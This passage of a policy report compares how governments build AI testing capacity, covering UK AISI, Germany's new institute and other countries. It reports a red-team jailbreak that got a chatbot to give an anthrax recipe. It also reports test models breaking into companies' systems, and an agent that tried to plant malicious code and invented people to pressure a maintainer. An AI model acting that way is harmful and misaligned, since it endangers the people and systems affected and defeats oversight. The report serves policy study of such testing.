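Participants split into groups, two of them run by staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight office. The groups discussed what might go wrong in a given future and what governments could do about it. The day ended with everyone discussing measures that had come up repeatedly. Participants could later comment on a draft of the report, which CIGI published in 2026.

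People who discussed the mildest scenario, a stall in which AI barely improves, concluded that the spread of existing AI would be enough to change national security. A department that doubts every forecast of rapid progress could still use that result.

Participants in the Hyperpower discussions seemed to assume that an ally's superintelligence was more likely to benefit them than a rival's. Those who imagined a Chinese superintelligence found no benefits in it, while those who imagined an American one argued over whether it might solve most of the world's problems. Asked what would happen if American politics changed the alliance with Canada, some suggested hoping to be on the Americans' good side. Hoping for goodwill is a weak plan, and an official who noticed this in a workshop would have time to write a better one.

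The report's main conclusion is that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including the possible development of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 per cent chance would make it irresponsible not to have plans. They separate "no regrets" policies, which would help in most futures (such as stronger cyber defence and incident reporting), from "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one (such as an international agreement that could halt work on superintelligence). Governments would normally carry out the "no regrets" policies and keep the "necessary bets" in reserve, but the report recommends that they consider starting on both now because there may be little warning.

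In the closing session, participants asked for an "AI mission office" in government and for early warning of new capabilities, with agreed measurements and a planned response when AI passes each threshold. Several said they had never before seen such a mix of people discuss these subjects. One said that "tech people feel guilty, but intel people just engage with the risks".

The choice of scenarios partly explains the main conclusion. Three of the five involve superintelligence, so participants were bound to spend much of the day on it, and their worries are not evidence that it is likely by 2030. The organisers acknowledge this and ask readers to consider the scenarios by asking "What if they occurred?" Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) similarly offers four scenarios as tools for questioning assumptions rather than as predictions.

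The Ottawa exercise was also a discussion, so nobody had to act out a crisis, for example by playing a minister who learns that an AI system is attacking the power grid and must decide whom to call. A crisis exercise would be better at finding gaps in a government's emergency procedures, but worse at getting officials to think about the next five years.

### Practice with current models

Apart from a posting to a lab or an institute, regular use of current models is the most direct experience of advanced AI that most officials can get. Simon Grimm reports in *Getting frontier access* that many officials in Brussels have not had this experience. In late 2025, the European Commission was still using OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was about a year and a half old, although Anthropic's much newer Claude Opus 4.5 was available. The Commission later moved to GPT-5.1. For private material, staff had to use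 outdated versions of Meta's open-weight Llama models.

Grimm argues that this leaves officials "blind to the sheer ability of AI models". Someone who has only seen Llama write a mediocre email will find it harder to believe that AI threatens a bank's computers than someone who has watched Anthropic's Fable write and run software. His account of the Commission comes from private conversations, so outsiders cannot check it, and he does not identify a decision that went wrong as a result. The mechanism is still plausible, because people judge a technology partly by the version they use.

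The Commission had reasons for these limits. With a closed model, whatever an official types usually goes to servers outside the institution's control, which is a problem if the text is a draft sanctions list. An institution can run an open-weight model on its own machines, but it then has to install newer versions itself. The Commission's strategy for applying AI also favours European systems in public administration, and many Europeans worry about depending on American companies now that the United States has become a less reliable partner. Grimm accepts the worry but thinks that requiring governments to buy European models would leave them with worse and more expensive ones. He would rather they bought from several companies, through a service that offers many models and hosts some in Europe.

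Most of these objections concern daily work, and training can avoid them. An official can spend an afternoon with the newest model on a separate laptop, using published documents or an invented case file, without exposing secrets or tying the ministry to a supplier. A useful exercise would be to give the same task to the office's approved model and to the best one on sale, then compare the results. The ministry would need to repeat the exercise every few months.

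Trying a model for an afternoon can also mislead officials. A model may fail at an easy task and then succeed at a much harder one, so an official who tries three tasks may overestimate or underestimate its abilities. And no one could have learned what Claude Mythos Preview could do to a computer network by using the chatbots on sale in April 2026.

### What the organisers count

Organisers mostly report attendance, such as 400 civil servants on UK AISI's course and 180 officials at the April workshop in the Philippines. These figures reflect people's interest or their managers' instructions to attend, but don't measure what they learned.

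Imperial's project and AI Safety Asia's jailbreaking exercise go further, because a teacher can watch participants use what they have learned. Written tests before and after would be better still, and need not be expensive. An organiser could hand out the British government's press release about a "40-fold improvement" in AI safeguards, ask what an adviser should find out before repeating the figure to a minister, and mark the answers against the UK AISI report behind it. The organiser could repeat the test with a different announcement three months later to see what participants remember.

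The Ottawa report doesn't compare what participants thought before and after the day. Its appendix is a good record of what they said, but many of them may have arrived with those views.

Showing that training changed a decision is harder. A ministry might find that a trained official wrote a better options paper, but the official might have written it without the training. Only an experiment comparing trained with untrained officials could rule that out.

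The Ottawa exercise's visible influence has been on public argument. *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, a later article from the Network for Strategic Analysis, cites it as concluding that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. That is close to the report's main finding, but it leaves out the other futures in the report, including one in which AI hardly improves and still changes national security.

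## The case for a national expert institute, and how Britain's works

A trained official can ask an AI company better questions about a new model, but usually still has to take the company's word for the answers. Supporters of a national institute see this as the main reason to build one. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak, who created UK AISI, told the New York Times in an interview that The Star republished.

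The British government had made the case at greater length when it founded the institute. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) pointed out that companies did most of the testing of advanced models themselves, to no common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results. It added that only governments can run some national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For example, if a chatbot gives instructions for making a nerve agent, the people best able to judge whether the instructions would work may be in a defence laboratory, and the law may forbid them to discuss the subject with a company's staff. A government without its own testers would have to share its secrets or leave the question unanswered.

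Supporters also want experts inside government because a minister may need advice the same day. A university could provide it, but might first need a contract, access to the AI model and security clearance for its staff. A government researcher who has recently tested the model can answer straight away. Kanishka Narayan, now Britain's AI minister, describes the aim as understanding AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact", according to Computer Weekly.

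The need for quick answers is a good reason to employ a few experts, but a weaker one for building a large laboratory. Five good people who keep up with published tests could answer many of a minister's questions the same day. They could not answer questions about a model that no one had yet reported on. Germany's cyber agency had this problem in the first week after the Mythos announcement.

### Two hundred people and £66 million

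UK AISI began as part of DSIT, not as a separate agency. DSIT (2026), an official statement of who was accountable for the department's money, lists bodies such as the Met Office separately but has no entry for the institute. The institute's staff came under the department's director general for AI, who reported to the permanent secretary, the department's most senior official.

In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government scrapped DSIT and split its work between the Cabinet Office, a new business department and the culture department, according to RUSI's *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*. Narayan became AI minister in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, with the right to attend cabinet, as Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* reported. At the end of November the AI Security Institute's website still described it as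 part of DSIT. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that the reorganisation would bring uncertainty and a loss of focus. But the AI Security Institute's work now has a minister who attends cabinet.

The AI Security Institute has about 200 staff, including people in policy, operations and national security, according to *Director AISI*, a Civil Service advert for one of its two top jobs. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times's figure of "roughly 100 employees", published in May 2026, probably covers only the technical staff. A government that plans to hire 50 researchers should expect to need nearly as many other people to support them and use their results.

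Two people run the institute as equals. The chief research officer directs the science, while the director handles policy, national security and operations. Adam Beaumont, who was interim director in the spring of 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Many of the policy and operations staff come from Downing Street, the security services or start-ups. This mix is useful because someone from a lab may know where a model's safeguards tend to fail, and someone from GCHQ may know how a hostile state would exploit those weaknesses.

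Some researchers study what people could do with AI, such as carrying out cyberattacks or making chemical and biological weapons, and how well companies' safeguards prevent it. Others study what AI might do without being asked. They test whether models can copy themselves, conduct AI research or manipulate people. They also work on "control", which means supervising a model safely even if its aims are somewhat wrong. Other research covers how AI could sway people's views and how society can cope as critical sectors come to depend on it.

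All this costs about £66 million a year, while the equivalent American body gets about $10 million. Mint reports that the institute also got £240 million from the government in 2025, but that is probably the same funding added up over between three and four years. The New York Times' figure of £360 million presumably covers a longer period. November's Budget will probably increase British funding, though only part of its £500 million is for testing.

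Even if all 200 staff earned £145,000, the most that anyone below the senior leaders can earn, salaries would take up £29 million of the institute's £66 million annual budget, before pensions and payroll taxes. The rest has to cover all other expenses, including computing. The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, which a country without such machines would have to rent or build. Another government could therefore spend £66 million a year and get much less testing done.

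### From a test to a decision

In May 2026 a New York Times reporter watched four of the institute's experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused when they asked directly. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, until it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The team that does this work passes its findings to the chatbot's developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. Many of these findings may need to go no further, because the developer can deal with them without a minister's decision.

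Results that matter for policy go to officials who can explain them to ministers. The AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead*, a job advert from early 2026, describes a nine-person strategy team that works with ministers' private offices, senior officials in the department and policy teams elsewhere in government. The successful candidate would lead all advice to ministers on AI security that spanned several subjects. Applicants had to prepare a ministerial briefing of no more than two pages on a topical AI issue. They could use AI to write it, but had to explain which model and prompts they used.

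The institute's director also advises ministers, and has to work with the chief research officer to make sure the advice is technically sound. The institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies, including the national security agencies.

None of these people can order a company to do anything. The 2023 paper ruled out declaring any system "safe" and left release decisions to the developers. The institute does not set regulation either, so other parts of government have to act on its findings, as the National Cyber Security Centre did after the Zero Energy test.

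The strategy team also works on laws that hinder testing. It recently worked on reforms to the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's law against hacking, and to the rules on testing for explicit material. Without such reforms, a researcher who checks whether a model will break into a computer or produce illegal images could be breaking the law. Any government that wants its own testers would need to review its criminal law before they start.

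Jade Leung's joint post gave the prime minister a shorter route to the test results, because he could ask someone who knew the tests at first hand. But her job in Downing Street covered much more than AI security. The government had asked her to help the country gain from transformative AI as well as prepare for its effects. Narayan later credited her with an AI deal with Ukraine and with setting up AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres. One adviser who understands both the benefits and the dangers can help a prime minister weigh them, but he may never hear two advisers disagree about them.

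The arrangement also depended heavily on one person. In September 2026 the government announced that Leung would leave both full-time posts at the end of the month for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government promised to appoint a new adviser to the prime minister "in due course". The institute's directors could still reach Burnham directly, and wrote to him two months later, but a letter is a poor substitute for an adviser who can answer his follow-up questions. A government that copies the joint post should have a successor in mind.

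### Hiring people whom the labs also want

AI specialists can often start a job within a week of applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The British civil service cannot normally hire that quickly. The Commission, which regulates its recruitment, requires fair and open competition, partly to stop ministers and officials from giving jobs to their friends.

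The law allows exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them. In 2024 the institute asked for help, and DSIT argued that the team had to start work quickly and needed skills that no other part of government could supply. The Commission responded with a trial of "Class Approvals". The institute could hire a small number of people for certain types of role without seeking permission for each appointment, so long as candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews. After regular reports on how the institute used this freedom, the Commission expanded the trial and raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make. It has since let other organisations use the method.

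A class approval differs from a bulk approval, which covers a group of named people. Both are rare, and departments have to report the details of each person they appoint, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025). The Commission publishes the data every six months, which gives outsiders some chance to spot favouritism, though only after the person has started work.

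The AI Security Institute had to pay enough to attract specialists, as well as hire them quickly. One of its job adverts says the research post is outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital specialists because it requires deep knowledge of frontier AI. The maximum for technical staff, £145,000, is high for a British official but far below what the labs pay, and many of the staff turned down pay packages worth millions. Some call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't expect to stay for a whole career. Policy staff earn much less. The strategy post paid between £54,415 and £64,995, less than half the technical maximum.

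The institute also hires foreigners. Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards, is American. He would probably have struggled to get the strategy job, which was open mainly to British, Irish, Commonwealth and some European nationals and came with no visa sponsorship, which DSIT could offer only for certain roles. For a country with few AI specialists, rules on nationality and visas may matter more than salaries.

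Peter Wallich, who helped create the institute's course for civil servants, told GovInsider that rigid promotion rules still frustrate staff and that security clearance is still slow. He also said that experts who have not lived in Britain for long may be unable to share what they know in secret meetings. A foreign researcher who finds a dangerous flaw might therefore need someone else to explain it to the intelligence agencies.

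Wallich also thinks that hiding applicants' names and using standard interview panels can make it harder to recognise people with rare skills. In a field this small, an interviewer may recognise an applicant's name from well-known research. But departments hide names to reduce discrimination, and an institute that stops doing so may end up hiring people its staff already know. Giving every applicant the same technical task would keep more of that protection, as long as the markers understood the subject.

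Class Approvals speed up the first appointment but don't help with promotion or clearance. If good people leave after two years because they can't advance, the institute has to keep replacing them.

Another difficulty with hiring from companies is that staff may have money or friends in the firms whose models they test. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic when he joined. People also move from government to AI companies. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected when Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), calls this a clear conflict of interest. Clifford's case does not involve the institute's staff, but a lab would have obvious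 reasons to hire someone who knew how the institute tests its models.

### No power to demand a model

The institute cannot force a company to hand over a model unless Parliament passes a law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities but warn that it depends on the labs' goodwill. In 2024 the science committee had already reported that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the previous year's AI summit (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The committee wanted the next government to identify any companies that had refused.

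Testing may also achieve little if nobody can act on the results. In May 2026 Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told the House of Commons that the institute's analysis of models before release had not stopped Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The institute has no power to delay a release, so even a perfect test would not have been enough. The minister had already told MPs that Britain also has binding rules, including some on illegal content.

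Narayan defends the voluntary approach by saying it has worked. In August 2026 he called Britain's access to models before release "really, really unique" and said that only the United States had anything similar, according to ITPro's *Reports*. He would consider a law to force testing if public safety required it. A month later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Onwurah asked him whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The White House then interrupted the institute's access for 17 days, which made his argument harder to sustain.

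A better argument for the voluntary approach is that companies may be more open with researchers who cannot punish them. The 2023 paper expressed hope that the institute would become a "trusted intermediary" between developers and government. The institute now claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, although the labs reportedly tell it nothing about training. Both accounts could be accurate if companies discuss only their safety work, in which case the voluntary approach has produced less openness than "privileged access" suggests.

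Officials have considered alternatives. Antony Declercq, formerly the institute's head of institutional strategy, led the government's work on designing institutions to regulate AI security, according to RAND's *Antony Declercq*. A separate regulator could enforce a legal duty on labs to submit models. It would use the institute's tests, and the institute's researchers could still talk to the labs informally.

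Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access. They suggest it help British testing firms grow, for example by setting the standards firms must meet before they can check AI used in critical infrastructure. It already gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which they think could become the industry's standard tool. They also want more research on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. These measures would keep the institute useful if a lab stopped cooperating. But helping British firms win contracts would make it harder for the institute to persuade other governments that it was neutral, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching its technical staff.

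### What the security focus leaves out

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025, *Letter AI Security Institute*). On the same day, a minister told Parliament that the institute's work did not focus on free speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" (Parallel Parliament).

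The minister also described these as the priorities that the team had "always focused on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which gave the institute four areas for its first tests. One was the effect of AI on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, psychological harm and damage to democracy. An AI system that wrongly refuses someone a benefit or a job harms that person, even though the error is not a security threat.

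The government answered that DSIT dealt with bias through other programmes, including a competition for ways to make AI fairer. This division of labour is reasonable, because universities and regulators can study discrimination without secret knowledge, while few people outside government can safely test whether a model helps someone make a weapon. The division was more convincing when one department was responsible for both. Now that DSIT is gone, ministers need to say who is responsible for the work on bias.

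The institute's work is broader than its name suggests. It has published a study showing that chatbots can change people's political opinions, and it still studies loss of control. Its website does not list employment among its research areas, which may be the biggest omission for many governments.

### Whom the institute answers to

In September 2026, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that the institute had left unanswered for weeks its request for a meeting about its inquiry into employment. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the meeting was central to gathering evidence. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, asked for a reply by 15 September and sent a copy to Narayan. The institute may have felt that it had little to say about jobs, and the government had abolished its department while the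 request was outstanding, but neither would justify the delay.

The Business and Trade Committee had already questioned Narayan and two other ministers in July, according to its *Oral evidence* (2026). British MPs usually hear about a department's work from its ministers, and the strategy lead's duties included briefing ministers for Parliament. MPs who rely on ministers' accounts get the institute's findings from politicians who also have a policy to defend.

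A separate agency would answer more directly to Parliament. The heads of DSIT's executive agencies, such as the Met Office, answered to MPs for how they spent public money, whereas the permanent secretary was responsible for the institute's spending. But an agency's staff may see less of ministers and hear about decisions later. A government could keep its institute inside a department and still require it to brief the relevant committees on fixed dates, in private when the results are secret. That would take a few days of senior staff time each year.

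## Institutes assembled from existing agencies

Many governments could not match UK AISI's staff or pay, and some would rather not create another public body. They can instead assemble an institute from existing agencies and add AI specialists. These agencies already have legal powers, staff with security clearance and long-standing contacts in industry, which a new institute would have to acquire.

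The best reason to build an institute from existing agencies is probably that their staff already know the country. Germany's Federal Network Agency regulates electricity, gas and telecommunications networks, so its engineers may already know which controls German grid operators use, or at least whom to ask. Machine-learning researchers in a new laboratory would have to find those engineers first.

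Germany enforces the EU's AI Act in much the same way. According to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026), the financial supervisor BaFin and the federal states' media authorities remain responsible for AI in their own sectors so that companies can keep dealing with people they know. The agency coordinates the work and supervises product sectors that had no regulator before.

Many existing agencies also have mandates that predate general-purpose AI, including four in five of the governance bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped in twenty jurisdictions. Duties to report incidents often run through channels that governments created for other purposes, so they apply to the firms those channels already covered. A banking supervisor can require a bank to report that its chatbot has failed, but it usually has no authority over the company that trained the model.

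### Germany's "virtual" start

Germany's National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI institute. It was to start as a "virtual" institution, using the staff and structures of the network agency and the federal cybersecurity office (BSI), and find a location later, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. The interior and digital ministries share the lead. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger wanted world-class experts who could quickly test models such as Claude Mythos and advise the government on them.

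The institute opened in Berlin on 31 August as AISI Deutschland, dpa-AFX reported. Its job is to assess what advanced models mean for Germany, advise the federal government and work with European and transatlantic partners on common standards. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that Germany had endorsed an international statement supporting such institutes in May 2024, more than two years before it decided to create one. Starting virtually allowed the institute to open within twelve weeks of the council's decision.

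Opening the institute did not get Germany a test of Mythos. In late October the BSI was still exchanging information with Anthropic and had run no tests of its own on the model, according to mobiFlip's *250 Millionen Euro für sichere KI, aber keine Kennzeichnungspflicht*, a report on the government's answers to parliamentary questions. UK AISI had published its test results in April. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic decides who gets the model and the British institute had been working with the labs since 2023, but it suggests that how quickly an institute opens is a poor measure of progress.

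The government also had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026), a parliamentary news item of 27 October. It intended to build the institute step by step. That is a sensible way to avoid an expensive mistake, but specialists with offers from labs may not accept a job that might not exist in three years.

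### Two agencies, two meanings of safety

German has one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, but the government has divided the two between its agencies. The BSI handles security, which means protecting AI systems and their data from attack and misuse. The network agency handles safety, which means preventing unintended errors. dpa-AFX gives as examples a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late and a medical AI that misses a tumour on an X-ray.

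Some of the most worrying cases involve both agencies. In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real companies' computers during tests, though nobody had planned for them to. The BSI covers break-ins, while the network agency covers AI systems that do things their operators did not intend. If a minister asks whether the same thing could happen to a German hospital, someone has to combine the two agencies' answers, and a disagreement between them may be escalated to two ministries. The government could avoid much of this by naming one person to sign every assessment.

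According to Pralle and colleagues, proposals for the permanent institute go beyond cybersecurity to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to the loss of human control over AI. These subjects don't clearly belong to either the BSI or the network agency. Neither agency specialises in biology, for example, so testing whether a model helps someone make a pathogen would need staff from elsewhere.

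The institute's final scope is also in dispute. The council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, but the digital ministry has promised to add subjects in a second phase. The ministry also wants the institute to look at the opportunities of AI and to pass security findings to businesses and civil society. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants it to study only the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) would include privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment, healthcare and policing, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026).

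Some advocates of more research also worry about duplication. Three DFKI researchers and colleagues from Oxford, Freiburg and the CISPA security research centre wrote a detailed concept for a German institute. One of them, Kevin Baum, warns in CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* that Germany should not "simply build another centre and contribute to fragmentation".

Industry associations argue that other authorities already deal competently with labour law, consumer protection and data protection. This is a reasonable argument for giving the institute a narrow mandate, and it is stronger in Germany than in a country with few regulators. But it holds only if those authorities can get help from people who understand the models. A labour inspectorate that has to judge software for ranking job applicants may need an AI specialist for a week, and the institute could lend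 one without taking over labour law.

An institute with a narrow mandate still has to decide which models to examine. Pralle and colleagues would go beyond the general-purpose models that the AI Act treats as posing a systemic risk. For example, they would include a model trained on genomes, which might help someone design a dangerous pathogen even though it can't hold a conversation. They accept that too broad a definition would stretch the institute's staff.

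### Sharing an office with the enforcers

UK AISI can tell companies that it has no power to punish them. Germany's institute can say the same because the government has given it no regulatory role, but its two host agencies do have such powers. The BSI enforces information security rules, and the network agency is central to Germany's enforcement of the AI Act.

Pralle and colleagues explain how this could discourage a lab from cooperating. Suppose a company lets the institute test an unreleased model and tells the institute's staff about a weakness in the safeguards. The network agency cannot enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, because that is the European Commission's job. But it can ask the Commission to use its powers when that would help the agency's own supervision. The company may fear that the request would be based on what it had volunteered, so next time it might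 say less or refuse the test.

The suggested remedy is to give the two agencies only general findings about frontier AI, leaving out anything that identifies a developer or that a regulator could use. This would reassure companies but lose some of the benefit of building on existing agencies. If a model can break into a type of router that German hospitals use, the BSI needs the details to warn the hospitals properly. A written rule could let the institute share information about flaws in German systems while withholding what a developer had said about its model. The staff who see confidential material would also have to stay off enforcement cases, which is hard to arrange in a small team.

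Wählisch worries instead that the institute will find something serious and nobody will act. He wants Germany to settle in advance which authority can demand corrective action, when the institute must involve the BSI, the network agency or the Commission's AI Office, and when it should tell the public. Almost none of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues examined had the power to act on their findings, and the EU was the only jurisdiction in the sample that legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

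Both worries are justified, and they conflict. A lab will share most with an institute that never passes anything on, but such an institute wouldn't protect anyone. Germany could publish a short list of findings that the institute's staff must report, such as an immediate danger to life or to critical infrastructure, and keep the rest confidential. Companies would then at least know the terms before they handed over a model.

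The institute's own testing can cause harm as well. In the most serious incident that UK AISI disclosed in July 2026, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The testers had deliberately given the agent internet access and were not actively monitoring it. Wählisch recommends an independent process for reviewing such incidents. Germany has a particular reason to want one, because the BSI would otherwise both run the tests and investigate any break-in they caused.

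On 13 November, the German parliament first debated a motion from the opposition Greens to turn the institute into an independent testing body and give the BSI more staff, money and equipment, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026). The motion also calls for binding safety requirements for AI systems that develop themselves or other AI systems. Parliament referred it to committees.

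### A state-owned company or a public authority

German law makes it hard for bodies that depend on federal money to pay AI specialists well, because the *Besserstellungsverbot* (ban on preferential treatment) stops them from paying staff more than comparable federal employees. The payroll company Rise has recorded a 45 per cent increase in pay for specialists in AI safety and alignment since 2023. The proposals in the German debate would give the institute from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, but under the ordinary rules it could not spend that money on competitive salaries.

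Pralle and colleagues therefore favour a limited company (GmbH) wholly owned by the federal government. Their model is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. A law in place since 2023 lets SPRIND decide for itself to exceed the pay limit when it has compelling reasons, and carry 30 per cent of its annual federal allocation into later years. An institute with €75 million a year could carry over €22.5 million, for example to fund a large test of a model released in January instead of November.

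The idea has support outside the legal profession. *AI Security Institute* (2025), a lobby-register entry by Kira, a group that works on AI risks, recommends a federally owned company modelled on SPRIND. Bitkom (2026) wants the cabinet to found such a company soon and parliament to pass a law exempting it from the pay rule.

The government would keep control as the company's only shareholder. It would appoint the director, could issue instructions and would have extensive rights to information. Parliament would find oversight harder, because its members would have to go through a ministry to question a company that is meant to work at arm's length.

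Turning the institute into a company would not by itself raise pay. SPRIND's freedoms come from its special law, and Pralle and colleagues leave open whether parliament could grant the same freedoms to a public authority. Britain pays its testers more while keeping them inside a ministry, so higher pay does not require a company everywhere, though German public-service law is different. A separate company would also take the institute out of the two agencies just as its staff had learned to work with them. If the pay exemption is what matters, parliament may be able to act faster by passing the exemption first and settling the legal form later.

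### Berlin or the regions

The government chose Berlin for the first phase, reportedly to keep the institute close to ministers. It has not decided where the larger second-phase institute will be. Bavaria had campaigned for Munich, and some members of parliament preferred Dresden or Darmstadt. Saarland offered to help with costs, possibly including rent for a time, if the institute came to Saarbrücken. The city has a university, the DFKI, CISPA and branch offices of both host agencies.

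Pralle and colleagues think Berlin is the better choice for the second phase too, because the staff will often have to advise several ministries at short notice and discuss secret material in person. The foreign intelligence service moved its headquarters from Pullach, near Munich, to Berlin for similar reasons. The Saarland's case is partly about regional development, which is legitimate but has little to do with advising a chancellor. A compromise with advisers in Berlin and a laboratory in Saarbrücken would please more people, but it would divide the staff between cities as well as between agencies.

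### Other ways to put an institute together

France made a choice similar to Germany's. Its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security joins four existing organisations and is not a separate legal entity, as Wählisch describes. Other countries have hosted their institutes in a ministry, a university or a government programme. The table shows four institutes as their governments first set them up, and their funding and staff may have changed since.

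| Country and year | Host | Source of expertise | First tasks | Money | Link to ministers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2025 | No separate legal entity | The cybersecurity agency, a digital research institute, a testing laboratory and a unit that supports digital regulators | Evaluating models, studying security risks, supporting regulators | No figure at the launch | The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it |
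| Canada, 2024 | The federal industry department | The National Research Council and academics funded through CIFAR, a research organisation | Research on risks and on ways to test for them | C$50 million over five years | Inside a minister's department |
| Singapore, 2024 | The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | University researchers | Testing methods, safer model design, policy research | S$50 million for the centre, announced in 2022 | Through the state's media and technology regulator |
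| India, 2025 | The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Universities and other partners around a small centre | Safety research suited to India's languages and society | About ₹20 crore (roughly US$2.5 million) for the mission's whole safety strand | The information technology ministry |

France's programme combines expertise in cyberattacks, laboratory testing and regulation, and the prime minister's office helps run it. But each of the four partners still has its own director and priorities, so a ministry that wants an urgent test may find them all busy with other work. It could also be unclear to ministers which partner is responsible for a late or mistaken assessment.

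Singapore avoided that problem by giving the job to one university centre. A university can usually hire foreign researchers faster than a ministry can, and its staff can publish. But they have no legal authority over companies and may lack security clearance.

Canada's institute has the most direct access to a minister because it sits inside a government department. Much of its research happens elsewhere, which lets the government draw on professors who would not join the civil service. The department still needs a few specialists of its own for urgent advice.

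India's original allocation for the whole safety strand, meant to last several years, is less than UK AISI spends in two weeks. It can fund research on whether a model's safeguards still work in Tamil or Bengali, which British testers are unlikely to prioritize. India would do better not to promise a British-style laboratory, because the allocation is too small to pay for one.

Some countries took part in international work before they had an institute. Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI institutes in 2024, when it had a presidential envoy for technology and a digital ministry but no testing body. Wählisch now counts it among the countries with an institute. A well-connected envoy costs very little and can reach a president quickly, but the arrangement depends heavily on one person, as with Jade Leung's joint post in Britain.

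### Staffing the EU's AI Office

The European Commission put its AI Office inside its own administration. The office evaluates general-purpose models and can enforce the AI Act against their developers, which gives it legal authority that UK AISI lacks. It must also follow the Commission's rules on hiring and pay.

Grimm thinks those rules keep specialists away. He praises some of the office's staff as excellent and committed, but says that its pay scales are rigid and hiring takes months. He also objects that the office balances recruitment between member countries, which he believes makes many parts of the Commission less effective. He gives no figures for rejected offers or unfilled posts, so his account does not show how many good candidates the office has lost.

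The Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it launched the office in 2024. That would make the office one of the larger bodies of its kind, but the figure includes lawyers, economists and administrators as well as people who can test a model. The Commission could answer Grimm more directly by publishing how many technical posts are vacant, how long it takes to fill one and how many people turn down an offer.

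The Commission could speed up hiring for a few technical posts, much as Britain did. Raising pay above the EU's scales would be harder, because the scales are part of the law on EU staff and other departments would ask for the same exception.

EU law requires the institutions to recruit from as wide a range of member states as possible, though it forbids them to reserve a post for any nationality. An office that can fine a company across 27 countries will be accepted more easily in Warsaw or Lisbon if its staff are not nearly all French and German. But perhaps only a few dozen people in Europe have tested the safeguards of frontier models, and they are unlikely to be spread evenly across the continent. The office could balance nationalities across its staff as a whole and ignore nationality when it hires for its most specialised posts.

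A well-staffed AI Office would still leave work for national governments. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market as a whole, not by any one country's exposure, and national security remains each member state's responsibility, as Pralle and colleagues note. A small member state could leave most testing to the AI Office and have its own cyber and energy agencies use the results, but it would need an agreement with the Office to receive them in time.

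## The case for sharing experts across borders

A country that cannot staff its own testing institute can borrow experts, or send its officials to work alongside them abroad. One reason to do so is that specialists are scarce. The AI safety unit of the EU's AI Office has just over 40 people, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If all 27 member states wanted a unit that size, they would need more than a thousand people. Even the United States is short of experts. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O’Brien, Williams and colleagues, finds that the federal government has some capable teams, but that these are often small and overstretched and that most of the relevant experts work elsewhere.

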